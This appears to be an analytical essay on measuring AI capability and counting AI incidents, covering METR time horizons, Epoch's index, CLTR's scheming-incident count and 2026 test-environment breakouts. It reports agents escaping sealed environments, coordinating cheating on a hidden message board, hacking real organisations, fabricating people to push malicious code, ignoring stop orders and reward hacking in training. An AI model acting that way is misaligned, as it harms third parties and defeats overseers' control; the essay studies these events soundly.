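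Each AI system then makes about six attempts at every task. How long it takes doesn't count, and it is usually several times faster than a person. Reviewers check for attempts in which the system tricked the scoring program. Finally, the researchers fit a curve that relates the system's chance of success, *p*, to the human time in minutes, *t*:

ln(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)) = *a* − *b* × log₂(*t*)

Here *a* reflects how able the system is, and *b* how fast its chances fall each time the task length doubles. Suppose, with invented numbers, that *a* is 4.2 and *b* is 0.6. For a 16-minute task, log₂(*t*) is 4, the right-hand side is 1.8, and the chance of success is 86%. At 128 minutes the right-hand side is zero and the chance is 50%, so the system's 50% time horizon is a little over two hours. At 17 hours its chance is 14%. For an 80% chance of success, the task has to be much shorter, about 26 minutes.

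A two-hour horizon measures task difficulty and doesn't mean that the system can work alone for two hours. It also doesn't mean that the system has a 50% chance of succeeding on every two-hour task. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, but on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

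GPT-4 had a time horizon of about 4 minutes. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a horizon of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The 228-task series ended in May 2026 with an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reports a horizon of at least 16 hours for that model, with an interval of 8.5 to 55. The intervals are wide because only five of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, and METR warns that measurements above that length are unreliable. These figures are good evidence that Mythos Preview is far ahead of GPT-5, but they give little indication of whether it is ahead of Opus 4.6.

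*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) presented METR's next round of measurements. The new suite includes far longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Longer tasks should help with the shortage at the top of the scale, but they also change what the scale measures. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reported that enlarging an earlier suite showed the researchers how important it was to define the range of tasks over which they wanted to measure performance. A time horizon always depends on the pool of tasks used to measure it, just as a list of cases depends on the search that produced it.

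### Whether human time measures difficulty

METR's curve assumes that difficulty rises by the same amount each time the time a human needs for a task doubles, whether from one minute to two or from four hours to eight. Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, tested this assumption on the results of 26 AI systems. They estimated the relationship between human time and difficulty from the data, requiring only that longer tasks never become easier on average. Their fuller model also estimated a separate difficulty for each task from the systems' successes and failures. To check that the extra flexibility wasn't just fitting noise, they repeatedly set aside about a fifth of the groups of related tasks and predicted those results from the rest. Their predictions were better than those from a version of METR's formula on all 12 measures of accuracy, although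 for most individual systems the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

Difficulty rose fairly steadily with the time a task takes humans, except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it hardly rose. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore a much smaller achievement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, even though both are tenfold increases. The new horizons differ from METR's mostly for GPT-4-era systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and some fall outside METR's 95% confidence intervals. For the strongest systems, the methods nearly agree. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the rapid growth. Neither they nor METR use release dates in the fitting, so a rising line can't be an artefact of the axes as it is in Kurzweil's chart.

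Their fuller model gives each system an ability score, which they then convert into hours. When they rescaled the ability scores to match METR's published horizons, the two agreed almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.996. Their own time horizons agreed with METR's visibly less well. METR's figures thus seem to be a good measure of general ability on these tasks, but a less exact measure of the length of task a system can handle.

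Another result suggests that this is because something besides length makes a given task easy or hard for a given system. If human time alone determined a system's chance of success, and its attempts were independent, all of a system's attempts at a task should have the same outcome in about 60% of cases. They did in 83%. A person may spend half an hour looking up commands that a model has memorised, or on a chain of small decisions in which the model goes wrong. Outside software, the link between human time and success can be weaker still. Nguyen and Fithian cite METR's own attempt to apply the method to understanding videos, where human time predicted success poorly, and a study by Mertens and colleagues that found the same for a broad range of paid work. Nguyen and Fithian also see no reason in principle why the relationship should stay linear for tasks much longer than a day.

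The human times are uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the horizons to allow for this. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between one person and another would shift them by a factor of 2.3 either way. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. This is expected when an error stretches all the task times by the same factor, because every system's horizon then changes by that factor and the ratios between them stay the same. An error that grows with task length would affect the doubling time more. For example, METR may have given the harder tasks to stronger people, which ErnestScribbler says the public data can't rule out.

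So the ranking of systems is better supported than their horizons in hours. A comparison of two systems is most reliable when their horizons are far apart and both lie in a range with plenty of tasks.

### Linking tests through the models that took them

Many tests have no human times, and most become useless within a few years because the best models get nearly everything right. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, found a way to join such tests into one long scale. The team came from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, and Google DeepMind. Their formula gives each model a capability, *C*, and each benchmark a difficulty, *D*, and a slope, *s*:

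score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*s* × (*C* − *D*)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. Scores flatten out near 100% for models far above that point and near zero for models far below it.

Models that have taken more than one test link the tests to each other. Suppose both slopes are 1, and an older model scores 50% on an easy test and 12% on a hard one. By the formula, the hard test is two units more difficult. A newer model has taken only the hard test and scored 50%, so it must be two units more capable than the older one. The formula also predicts that the newer model would score 88% on the easy test, which can be checked by giving it that test. If no model had taken both tests, scores on one could not be compared with scores on the other.

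Ho and colleagues fitted all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes at once, using 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They left out models with scores on three benchmarks or fewer, because those add few links between benchmarks. They set the zero point, which is arbitrary, at the difficulty of WinoGrande, an older benchmark. On this scale, the March 2023 version of GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. The Epoch Capabilities Index uses the same method with different units, and Epoch AI keeps adding new results to it.

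The scale has passed one useful test. Ho and colleagues used about 60% of the models that also had METR time horizons to find a formula for converting capability into horizon, and tried it on the remaining 40%:

horizon in minutes = e^(3.69 × *C* − 4.58)

The correlation was high, with an R² of 0.85. The formula gives just under 4 minutes for GPT-4 and about 3 hours for GPT-5, close to the values in METR's series. Both scales draw heavily on programming, mathematics and reasoning, so their agreement is weaker support than agreement between unrelated measures would be. But it does show that the ordering of models isn't specific to METR's choice of tasks.

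The conversion formula also supports part of Lewis's complaint. Adding a fixed amount to *C* multiplies the horizon by a fixed factor, so the same run of models can appear as a straight line in *C* and as exponential growth in hours. Both descriptions are accurate, but neither scale shows whether equal steps in *C* or equal steps in hours are equal steps in capability. A writer who calls progress steady or explosive should therefore name the unit.

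A single number also hides differences in what models are good at. Claude models did better than the formula predicted on SWE-bench Verified, which tests software repair, and several did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which involves images. Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. Adding programming tests to the index would therefore favour Anthropic, and adding image tests would favour Google. The weighting can also change without any new information. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their method would in effect count a benchmark twice if someone split it into two similar halves.

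### What a common scale buys, and what it leaves out

The main benefit of a single scale is that the results can contradict the person who draws the chart. A run of models with the same time horizon, for example, would count against the trend. This works only if models aren't left out of the record. METR states that its reporting is not a complete record of the most capable models, and in spring 2026 METR's page listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as recent models without a time horizon. METR attributes the gaps to limited capacity and the weeks each evaluation takes, which have no obvious connection with how well a model did.

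A scale mostly leaves out work that its makers couldn't score. Both METR's original suite and most benchmarks reward answers that a computer can check, and developers can use the same kind of automatic check to train their models. In Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?*, the three measures that showed progress speeding up were concentrated in programming and mathematics, and its researchers caution that other kinds of work may not have sped up as much. METR designed its November 2026 tasks partly to look beyond this range. Newsroom America reports that models had to design new AI evaluations and that METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

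In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Kelly Hong of Epoch AI tried a different check, giving six models real tasks from the organisation's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index, met the standard expected of an employee. The index may still be right about which models are best, but the result shows that an employer can't judge from a record score alone whether a model can do a job.

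*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the sceptical writer Ramez Naam (2026), compares horizons on research work inside OpenAI and Google with METR-style horizons that forecasters had inferred from Epoch's index. At 80% reliability, the inferred horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. These ratios combine at least two things: the difference between tidy tasks and messy work, and any error in converting index scores into hours. They are a strong reason not to read a benchmark horizon as the length of job a company can hand to an AI system. They are weaker evidence about whether systems are improving, because a system could be far worse at messy work than at tidy tasks and still be getting better at both.

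Neither scale measures what a system tends to do. A model's place on the Epoch index doesn't show how likely it is to leave its test environment, and the three break-ins that IST grouped together can't be placed on a scale of hours. Anyone who wants to show that such events are becoming more common has to count them.

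## Whether more reports mean more incidents

A count of AI incidents can rise for five reasons. The systems may misbehave more often each time someone uses them, or people may simply use them more. More people may be looking for misbehaviour, reporting it may have become easier, or whoever keeps the count may have begun to accept milder events. These causes multiply:

reports = uses × incidents per use × share of incidents that reach the count

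Attention, ease of reporting and the definition all affect the last term. The table shows three ways monthly reports could rise from 65 to 319. All figures above the bottom row are invented.

| | First month | Later, same rate | Later, higher rate | Later, lower rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent sessions | 10 million | 25 million | 10 million | 50 million |
| Incidents per 1,000 sessions | 1 | 1 | 4.9 | 0.5 |
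| Incidents | 10,000 | 25,000 | 49,000 | 25,000 |
| Share that reach the count | 0.65% | 1.276% | 0.65% | 1.276% |
| Reports counted | 65 | 319 | 319 | 319 |

In the "same rate" column, use grows two and a half times and the reported share doubles, so the count rises almost fivefold even though an agent is no more likely to misbehave in a given session. In the last column, agents misbehave half as often, but the count rises just as much.

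The row of incidents, which goes up in all three versions, is the one to use for judging how much damage agents are doing. Judging whether the systems' propensities are getting worse requires the number of incidents per use, but public counts almost never include the number of uses.

### From 3.4 million posts to 698 incidents

The two totals in the bottom row are real and come from *Scheming in the wild*, by Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a London think tank. They wanted evidence from ordinary use rather than contrived experiments. People often post a screenshot when an AI system does something alarming, so the team collected such posts from X (formerly Twitter) between 12 October 2025 and 12 March 2026. The search returned 3,391,950 posts that mentioned AI, used a word associated with scheming or an expression of shock, and included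 an image or a link to a shared chat.

A cheap language model then discarded the clearly irrelevant posts. Its instructions were to keep anything borderline, and it kept 183,420 posts, or about 5%. A stronger model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, read these, including the text in the screenshots, and scored each from 0 to 9 for the strength of the evidence. It was told to assume an ordinary error and give the lower score when in doubt. 895 posts scored 5 or more. Many described the same event, and merging them left 698 incidents.

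To check the scoring, two experts rated 52 posts by hand. Their agreement with each other was 0.70, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect, and Opus 4.6's agreement with their consensus was 0.77. These are respectable figures, but the team had picked the 52 posts to include both examples of each behaviour and irrelevant posts, a mixture that is easier to sort than borderline cases. The real data are mostly borderline, with 516 of the 698 incidents scoring exactly 5, which means clear evidence of a behaviour that is minor, only partly documented or of uncertain credibility. A threshold of 6 would have left 182 incidents.

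The incidents are "scheming-related", a category wider than scheming that includes disobedience without concealment and concealment without disobedience. In the only incident to score 8, an agent published a blog post shaming a volunteer who had rejected its proposed change to matplotlib, a widely used piece of software. In another, an agent deleted or archived hundreds of a user's emails while the user repeatedly told it to stop. Other cases may be plain mistakes. For example, when asked to clear a cache, Google's coding tool Antigravity wiped an entire drive, including years of photographs. Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge that misunderstood instructions may explain the more severe harms they found better than covert pursuit of a goal does.

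The label for the incidents has become broader as the count has been repeated. The paper's "scheming-related" incidents became "loss of control" incidents in the project that grew out of it, and news reports then described systems slipping or escaping their users' control. Someone who reads only the news reports may think there were 698 escapes.

### What the comparison series can show

The team found 65 incidents in the first 32 days and 319 in the last 32, which is 4.9 times as many and a rise from 2.0 a day to 10.0. According to statistical tests, the probability that daily fluctuations would produce such a difference is far below one in a billion. The tests can't show whether the rise came from the models, their users or the people posting.

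The team compared the number of incidents with two broader counts of posts over the same months. Posts that passed the first filter rose from 31,159 to 53,449, a factor of 1.7. Posts that mentioned AI with a negative reaction rose from 151,683 to 192,479, a factor of 1.3.

These comparisons rule out the possibility that the 4.9-fold rise came only from more people complaining about AI on X, because complaints should then have risen about as much as incidents. They are also evidence against the incidents being mostly the classifier's mistakes. If the classifier had wrongly accepted a fixed share of posts, 1.7 times as many posts would have produced 1.7 times as many incidents. Instead, incidents rose from about 0.2% of the filtered posts to 0.6%. The scoring standard probably didn't change either, because one model scored all the posts. That model came out only in February 2026, so it must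 have scored the autumn posts retrospectively.

Neither comparison series accounts for growth in the use of agents, because both measure how much people complain and not what they were using. Agents can do things that chatbots can't, such as delete a database, so their users can post screenshots of more serious failures. If a thousand programmers switch from chatbots to agents and complain just as often, the number of complaints stays the same but the number that score 5 or more rises. People may also have learned to post better evidence, which Shaffer Shane and colleagues mention as a possible explanation.

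If the 1.7-fold rise in filtered posts is a fair measure of the growth in attention, agent use would have had to grow about 2.9-fold in four months for the number of incidents per use to stay the same. The filtered posts may overstate the growth in attention, because a real increase in misbehaviour gives people more to post about. In that case, use would have had to grow even more.

A near-tripling isn't far-fetched, given what was released in those months. OpenClaw, a free framework for running agents, came out in November 2025, as did Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro. OpenAI released new versions of its coding agent Codex in December and February. Anthropic added teams of agents in February, and GPT-5.4 followed in March. Several of the incidents the paper describes from early 2026 involve OpenClaw, which hardly anyone could have been using in the first month of the count.

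The 4.9-fold rise is good evidence that people on X were encountering more of this behaviour, but weak evidence that the systems had become more inclined to it. A rise was likely whether or not the rate per use had gone up, so the likelihood ratio for a worsening propensity is close to 1. Shaffer Shane and colleagues write that the increase could come from more capable models, wider adoption, changes in reporting or changing propensities, and that a true estimate of propensity would require the number of interactions in which a model could have schemed but didn't. They add that some of the reports they counted may be fake, that X over-represents technology professionals, and that most incidents probably go unreported.

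These limits don't affect the paper's other main result, that deployed systems sometimes lie about their work or get round a restriction, because showing that this happens doesn't require knowing how often. Researchers had previously reported such behaviour mostly from experiments.

### Whether July 2026 was a record

CLTR has continued the count as the Loss of Control Observatory, with funding from the AI Security Institute. The observatory announced new figures at the end of August 2026. The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026) summarises them as more than 300 incidents in July, almost double the number in June. That does not look like a record, because the earlier paper had already counted 319 in its last month. IT之家's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026), a Chinese news report that gives more of the figures, explains that the record was for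 the 30 days ending on 7 August and that the previous record was an average of 10.5 incidents a day, set in March.

| Period | Days | Incidents | Incidents per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 October to 12 November 2025 | 32 | 65 | 2.0 |
| 9 February to 12 March 2026 | 32 | 319 | 10.0 |
| June 2026 | 30 | 158 | 5.3 |
| July 2026 | 31 | 306 | 9.9 |
| 9 July to 7 August 2026 | 30 | 338 | 11.3 |

July was therefore slightly below the level of February and March. The 30-day figure was a record, but only narrowly. If the March peak also covers 30 days, it amounts to 315 incidents, 23 fewer than the new figure. Counts of this size vary by about 18 either way by chance, and two such months with the same underlying rate would differ by 23 or more over a third of the time. Choosing the 30-day stretch after seeing the data also makes a record easier to find, just as choosing cases afterwards makes a trend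 easier to find. And if the use of agents grew by more than 8% between March and August while the share of incidents that were reported held steady, incidents per use fell.

Neither news report mentions a change of method, and the observatory was still working from posts on X, so the figures are probably comparable. A new classifier could change the count even if the number of incidents stayed the same. When Shaffer Shane and colleagues tried nine models on their 52 test posts, the models' agreement with the human experts ranged from fair to substantial. If the observatory replaces Opus 4.6, rescoring a few months of old posts with the new model would show how much the switch changes the count.

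The daily count rose steeply from the first row of the table to the last, but unevenly. By June it had fallen to about half its level in February and March, and a month later it had almost doubled. A company can change how its agents behave with one update, so real swings in incidents are possible. But public attention changes even faster, and people may have tired of posting about deleted files in the spring and started again in the summer.

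They had a reason to from mid-July, when it became public that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, as the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78* recounts. In *Has AI Gone Rogue?*, the computer scientist Cal Newport complained that stories of agents "going rogue" had dominated technology news ever since. The observatory's figures fit that timing. The record period, July 9 to August 7, contains 32 more incidents than July, so the first week of August had 32 more incidents than the first eight days of July.

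That agreement doesn't prove that news coverage caused the rise, since a real change in July would look similar. Daily figures could help separate the two explanations, because a jump that began before the break-in became public would count against the news as the cause. So would a much smaller rise in the filtered posts, the comparison that the original paper made. Later months will be harder to interpret because public attention surged again after 9 September, when a researcher resigned from Anthropic over the risk of human extinction (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #81*).

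Sceptics cannot rely on these figures either. The fall between March and June would have been an equally bad argument that agents were becoming safer.

### Counts built from the news

Older databases collect incidents mostly from journalism, which filters them differently. Shaffer Shane and colleagues argue that news outlets favour events that are novel, emotive or measurably harmful, especially those with a human story. They found that the AI Incident Database, a long-running public collection, contained only a small fraction of their 698 incidents. Atherton's *AI Incident Roundup* (2026) reports 148 additions to the database from May to July 2026, about half of what the observatory counted in July alone. In June and July 2025, the database added just over 60. Additions per month rose by about 60%, but editors may add an event weeks or months after it happened, so the increase partly reflects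 their work.

The bias can also change over time, in either direction. Editors run stories about a fashionable subject that they would once have ignored. After the novelty wears off, they don't cover yet another agent destroying a company's data, and a news-based count can stay flat while the problem grows.

These databases also define an incident very broadly. One entry in the AI Incident Database concerns a Californian police officer who used a licence-plate reader to track a woman he was seeing and her romantic partners. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that labels news stories automatically. It counted a 5% cut in the workforce at Barclays, a British bank, as an AI incident because AI had made some of the bank's work more efficient. It also logged the news of the observatory's July figures as a separate incident, under the title *Record Surge in AI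 Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026).

The monitor's total reached about 18,700 incidents and hazards in autumn 2026. Globaia's *Artificial Intelligence Observatory*, an advocacy page, describes an earlier total of more than 14,000 as real-world harms that are "rising sharply". The OECD itself observes that incidents seem to be getting more media attention but have fallen as a share of all AI news. This share is more useful than the total because it accounts for growth in AI coverage, but it still isn't a rate of harm, since more AI stories about stock prices would lower it without making any system safer.

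A tracker at MIT sorts the AI Incident Database's entries by type and compares each type's share from 2021 to 2025. Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation make up a growing share, while failures from lack of capability or robustness make up a shrinking one. Shares wouldn't change if reporting of every type grew at the same rate, so they are better evidence of a change in the mix of incidents than totals would be. But they could also change if journalists became more interested in fraud relative to other failures. The number of malfunctions could also have risen while their share fell.

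Small differences in definition and search effort produce very different totals. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026) counted three major incidents of agents evading containment by early September, when the observatory had identified 1,664 incidents under its own definition. Later that month Parekh (2026), in *AI*, citing the news site Axios, described incidents as going "from a trickle to a flood", because OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were by then investigating tens of thousands of episodes. Many of those episodes may be older behaviour that nobody had looked for. The number shows that far more had happened than the public knew, but without the date of each episode it doesn't show that misbehaviour was becoming more common.

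### Data that would settle the rate

The companies that run agents already hold most of the missing information. They know how many sessions take place, and each could publish incidents per million sessions for every model. An agent that works for six hours takes far more actions than one that finishes in a minute, so incidents per session can rise as sessions get longer, even if incidents per action stay level. It would be better still if the companies published how often agents encountered a restriction and how often they respected it.

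Even when incidents are reported as a rate, a company that searches harder will find more. Random audits avoid this problem because auditors pick sessions at random and examine each one to the same standard, whether or not anyone has complained. The samples need to be large. If agents misbehave in one session in 1,000, a sample of 10,000 sessions would contain about 10 incidents. If the rate doubled, the next sample would contain about 20, but chance could too easily produce the same difference. With 100,000 sessions, the counts would be about 100 and 200, a difference that chance would be unlikely to produce. AI models could do the first reading, as they did for *Scheming in the wild*, but people would have to check the results, because a classifier that wrongly flagged only 1% of innocent sessions would raise about 1,000 false alarms in a sample of that size.

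Mandatory reporting would help most with rare, serious events, which even a large random sample would probably miss. Shaffer Shane and colleagues mention that the European Union's AI Act sets deadlines of 2 to 15 days for reporting serious incidents. A legal duty makes the share of incidents that get reported depend less on what is in the news, though a company can report only what it has noticed. The observatory also wants AI companies to monitor and disclose serious incidents. If the companies agree, the number of reports will jump in the month they start, and anyone plotting the series will have to mark that month as a change in how incidents are counted.

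## How the cases are connected

How much a series of incidents proves depends on how they are connected, so even a complete count is not enough to judge it. Incidents with a shared cause add less evidence than independent ones. If each incident helped cause the next, their number matters less than how strong each causal link is.

### Shared causes

Take the claim that AI agents are becoming more inclined to exceed their limits, and three incidents in which agents did so. A critic points out that all three happened in one test environment, which may have been faulty. Suppose there is a 50% chance that it was. In a faulty environment, each incident has a probability of 0.9 whether or not the trend is real, because almost any agent would stray. In a sound one, each has a probability of 0.5 if the trend is real and 0.1 if it isn't. For a single incident, this gives

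P(incident, if the trend is real) = 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.7

P(incident, if it is not) = 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5

The likelihood ratio is 1.4. Three such ratios multiply to 2.7, which would be the right answer if the incidents had happened in three environments, each with its own 50% chance of being faulty. Because they happened in the same one, the correct calculation is

P(three incidents, if the trend is real) = 0.5 × 0.9³ + 0.5 × 0.5³ = 0.427

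P(three incidents, if it is not) = 0.5 × 0.9³ + 0.5 × 0.1³ = 0.365

and the ratio is only 1.17. Three incidents make it much more likely that the environment was faulty, and in a faulty environment incidents reveal nothing about the trend. The table shows what happens to a reader who started with a 20% probability for the trend.

| What the reader knows about the fault | Likelihood ratio of three incidents | Probability of the trend afterwards |
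|---|---|---|
| Certainly present | 1 | 20% |
| 50% likely, one environment for all three | 1.17 | 23% |
| 50% likely, separately in three environments | 2.7 | 41% |
| Certainly absent | 125 | 97% |

In the second row, the first incident raises the probability of the trend to 26%, but the next two lower it to 23%. Similarly, one speeding ticket suggests that a driver speeds, but three from the same camera start to suggest that the camera is faulty.

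Someone who wants to strengthen a list like this should therefore inspect the environment before looking for a fourth incident. Confirming that the environment was sound raises the ratio from 1.17 to 125, whereas more incidents from there would push it towards 1.

### Whether varied evidence is stronger

The example suggests a general rule, that evidence from different sources confirms a claim more strongly than the same amount of evidence from one source. Philosophers call this the variety-of-evidence thesis. In *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003), Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann proved that it has exceptions.

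An invented case illustrates their argument. An insider at an AI company answers two questions about its agents, and the true answer to both is yes if the trend is real and no if it isn't. There is a 20% chance that the insider knows the answers and gives them truthfully. Otherwise the insider guesses, and says yes a fifth of the time. Two yeses from this insider have a likelihood ratio of 7.25 in favor of the trend. If two different insiders, each with the same 20% chance of being reliable, answer one question each, their two yeses have a ratio of only 5.06. The ratio is higher for one insider because a guesser would rarely say yes twice, so the second yes is also evidence that the insider isn't guessing.

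François Claveau replied in 2013 that unreliable sources are often biased rather than random. If a fifth of the unreliable insiders say yes to everything and the rest say no to everything, a second yes from the same person adds nothing and the ratio stays at 2.25. Two people saying yes still give 5.06, so varied sources again provide stronger evidence. But Claveau also found that once sources can be partly independent, more independence doesn't always bring more confirmation. In 2019 he and Olivier Grenier concluded that the thesis is at best a rule of thumb.

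Claveau's version usually fits lists of AI incidents better. A test environment mistakenly connected to the internet stays connected on every run, so it resembles the insider who says yes to everything. Incidents from differently built environments are then stronger evidence than repeated incidents from the same environment.

### The incidents of summer 2026

The number of separate pieces of evidence from the summer of 2026 depends on what let the agents reach outside systems. At OpenAI, agents taking cybersecurity tests broke out of an environment that was meant to be sealed. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *They said they would build AI safely. Then it went rogue* (2026), the agents had set up a hidden message board in the spring, where they swapped ideas for cheating. Staff noticed the first breakout and cleaned up the affected system, but the agents got out again two days later.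 The company learned of the second breakout only when Hugging Face disclosed in July that unknown AI agents had hacked it.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests in which its Claude models had to break into fictional companies and find a hidden piece of data. The prompt said that they were in a simulation without internet access. But because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the contractor that had built the tests, the connection was open, so the models didn't have to break out of anything. In six of the 141,006 runs that Anthropic reviewed, Claude attacked a total of three real organisations, apparently taking them for part of the exercise. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts* reports that a wider search in August found a fourth incident, from January, which also involved a test obtained from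 Irregular. Meta disclosed a similar case, in which one of its models broke into a real company that had the same name as a fictional target. The Inquirer reports that this also resulted from Irregular's error.

UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. The institute says that these "were not separate incidents" and came mainly from one agent's sustained effort. It had deliberately given its agents internet access so that they could download tools. In the most serious case, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused.

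Counting every item separately gives 25 cases: 19 actions in Britain, four incidents at Anthropic, one at Meta and one at OpenAI. Grouping them by what let the agents out gives three: a broken seal, a contractor's mistake and a deliberate permission. Three is much closer to the right number for judging whether agents are becoming more inclined to overstep. Meta's case adds little beyond a second company, because the same mistake would probably have affected other companies' models too.

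The grouping fits Lowenstein Sandler's view that these were different kinds of failure, but they may still not be independent. IST's scheme assigns Level 2 partly because several indications converge on one warning sign. That convergence is persuasive only to the extent that the indications arose separately. The three enabling conditions IST names are reasons to doubt that they did, because agents with filters turned off, no monitoring and internet access could fail regardless of any trend.

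Yet conditions like these only make an incident possible. In the example above, the faulty environment made an incident 90% likely for any agent, but the British tests show that real conditions can have a much weaker effect. All seven models in those tests had open internet access and no cyber filters. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35, and the other five models in none of their 44. These shared conditions can't explain the difference, so something about the models must matter too. Even the nine Mythos 5 runs aren't independent, because one agent left instructions for reusing accounts it had set up, and later agents found and used them. The comparison would be evidence of a trend only if the models that took fewer unsanctioned actions were also the older ones.

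A similar comparison of Anthropic's incidents points the other way. The oldest of the three models Anthropic described in July recognised that it had reached real systems and carried on. Mythos 5 worked out that its plan would be a real attack if it was on the real internet, then persuaded itself that it was still in a simulation. The newest, an internal research model, stopped once it realised that its target was real. The contractor's mistake was the same in all three incidents, and the newest model behaved better than the older two. Anthropic warns against drawing much from three incidents outside a controlled experiment, and one model of each generation is a very small sample. But a writer who uses the incidents to show that models are getting worse has to explain why the newest model was the one that stopped.

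### When the shared cause is the trend

People who see a dangerous trend can reasonably reply that the shared cause is rising capability, which is the trend they are warning about. Joshua Saxe, who co-founded a cybersecurity firm, told the Inquirer that AI had become powerful enough in the previous six months to automate hacking. If the incidents clustered for that reason, their shared cause supports the warning.

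The arithmetic partly supports this. In the example, three incidents raise the probability of the trend from 20% to 23% and the probability of the shared fault from 50% to 97%. So a list that is poor evidence of a trend can still be excellent evidence of a cause its cases share. A writer therefore has to decide which claim the list is meant to support. One confirmed incident proves that current agents can break into real companies. If the claim is that agents are becoming more inclined to do so, higher capability is a rival explanation, because an agent that always tried every available route would now succeed more often. If the claim is that capability is rising, the scales in METR's and Epoch AI's work are better evidence than any list of break-ins.

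The advocate must also show that capability caused the incidents, rather than something else the cases had in common. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, told the Inquirer she thought the incidents at both OpenAI and Anthropic happened because the companies were moving too fast to do things well. Experts in Northeastern Global News' *AI has been stepping out of bounds. Should you be worried?* (2026) blamed human oversight and misunderstood instructions. Newport argues that a language model's output is unpredictable and doesn't reliably follow human norms, so letting software act on it unsupervised is a bad idea even though the software has no agenda of its own. If he is right, the summer's incidents happened because people gave such software more freedom, and the models needn't have changed at all.

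Several of these explanations can be true of one incident. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) sorts causes into system causes (such as training), contextual causes (such as the agent's instructions and tools), and cognitive causes (such as misunderstanding a request). In Anthropic's tests, the open connection was a contextual cause, and Claude's belief that it was in a simulation was a cognitive one. Whatever led Claude to go so far for a test score would be a system cause. Two incidents can therefore have different immediate causes but the same underlying cause.

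Anthropic has looked for that deeper cause. In July it described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than a model failure. A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) added two faults in the models: they may have interpreted the evidence in whatever way let them keep believing they were in a simulation, and they were willing to do harm to complete a narrow task. The company suspected that flaws in training had contributed. Its models learn partly by earning rewards on practice tasks, and they can pass some of these tasks by cheating. During a freeze on changes in the spring, Anthropic had flagged over 10% of these practice environments for problems including cheating and broken tasks.

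To test the idea, the company deliberately trained a model on 80 environments that rewarded cheating or could be made to. In simulations modelled partly on the summer's incidents, the resulting model broke out of its test environment and attacked other organisations' systems. Neither the same model before this training nor several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved to the same degree. This comparison is stronger evidence than another incident would be, because the researchers changed only the suspected cause. It establishes that flawed training can produce such behaviour, but not that it did so in the summer's incidents. Anthropic says that cheating in training isn't the only cause.

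If training was an important cause, incidents at different companies may be linked even when their test environments had nothing in common, because the companies use similar training methods. The incidents would then be weaker evidence that agents in general are going wrong, but better evidence that a particular way of training them makes them go wrong.

How far the incidents can be generalised also depends on which cause is right. In *Recent AI 'escapes' are a warning* (Ruwitch, 2026), an interview for American public radio, Jason Hausenloy of the Center for AI Safety worries that they will be the first in a series that may come to involve biological or chemical capabilities. The incidents give some reason to expect this if the cause was training that rewards success by any means, but none if it was a contractor's configuration error. Such training could affect an agent in a laboratory as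 much as one in a hacking contest.

Cases that lack the suspected shared cause are especially useful. In the example, an incident has a ratio of 5 if the environment is known to be sound, and 1.4 if the reader isn't sure. Ruwitch's report opens with a case of roughly the first kind. In April, an AI tool that a Utah software company was using for routine work deleted the company's entire customer database, despite a rule against destructive actions. No one was testing the tool for hacking skills. But deleting a client's data is a different failure from attacking a stranger, and a reporter had chosen the story because it fitted the theme. The institute says there is no clear sign, outside testing, of activity like that seen in its own tests.

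METR wants companies to log such incidents and investigate the root causes of the most serious ones, ideally with independent researchers. The main questions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, would be what motives lay behind the behaviour and how training and deployment produced those motives. The answers would show which incidents to count together.

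### When one development leads to the next

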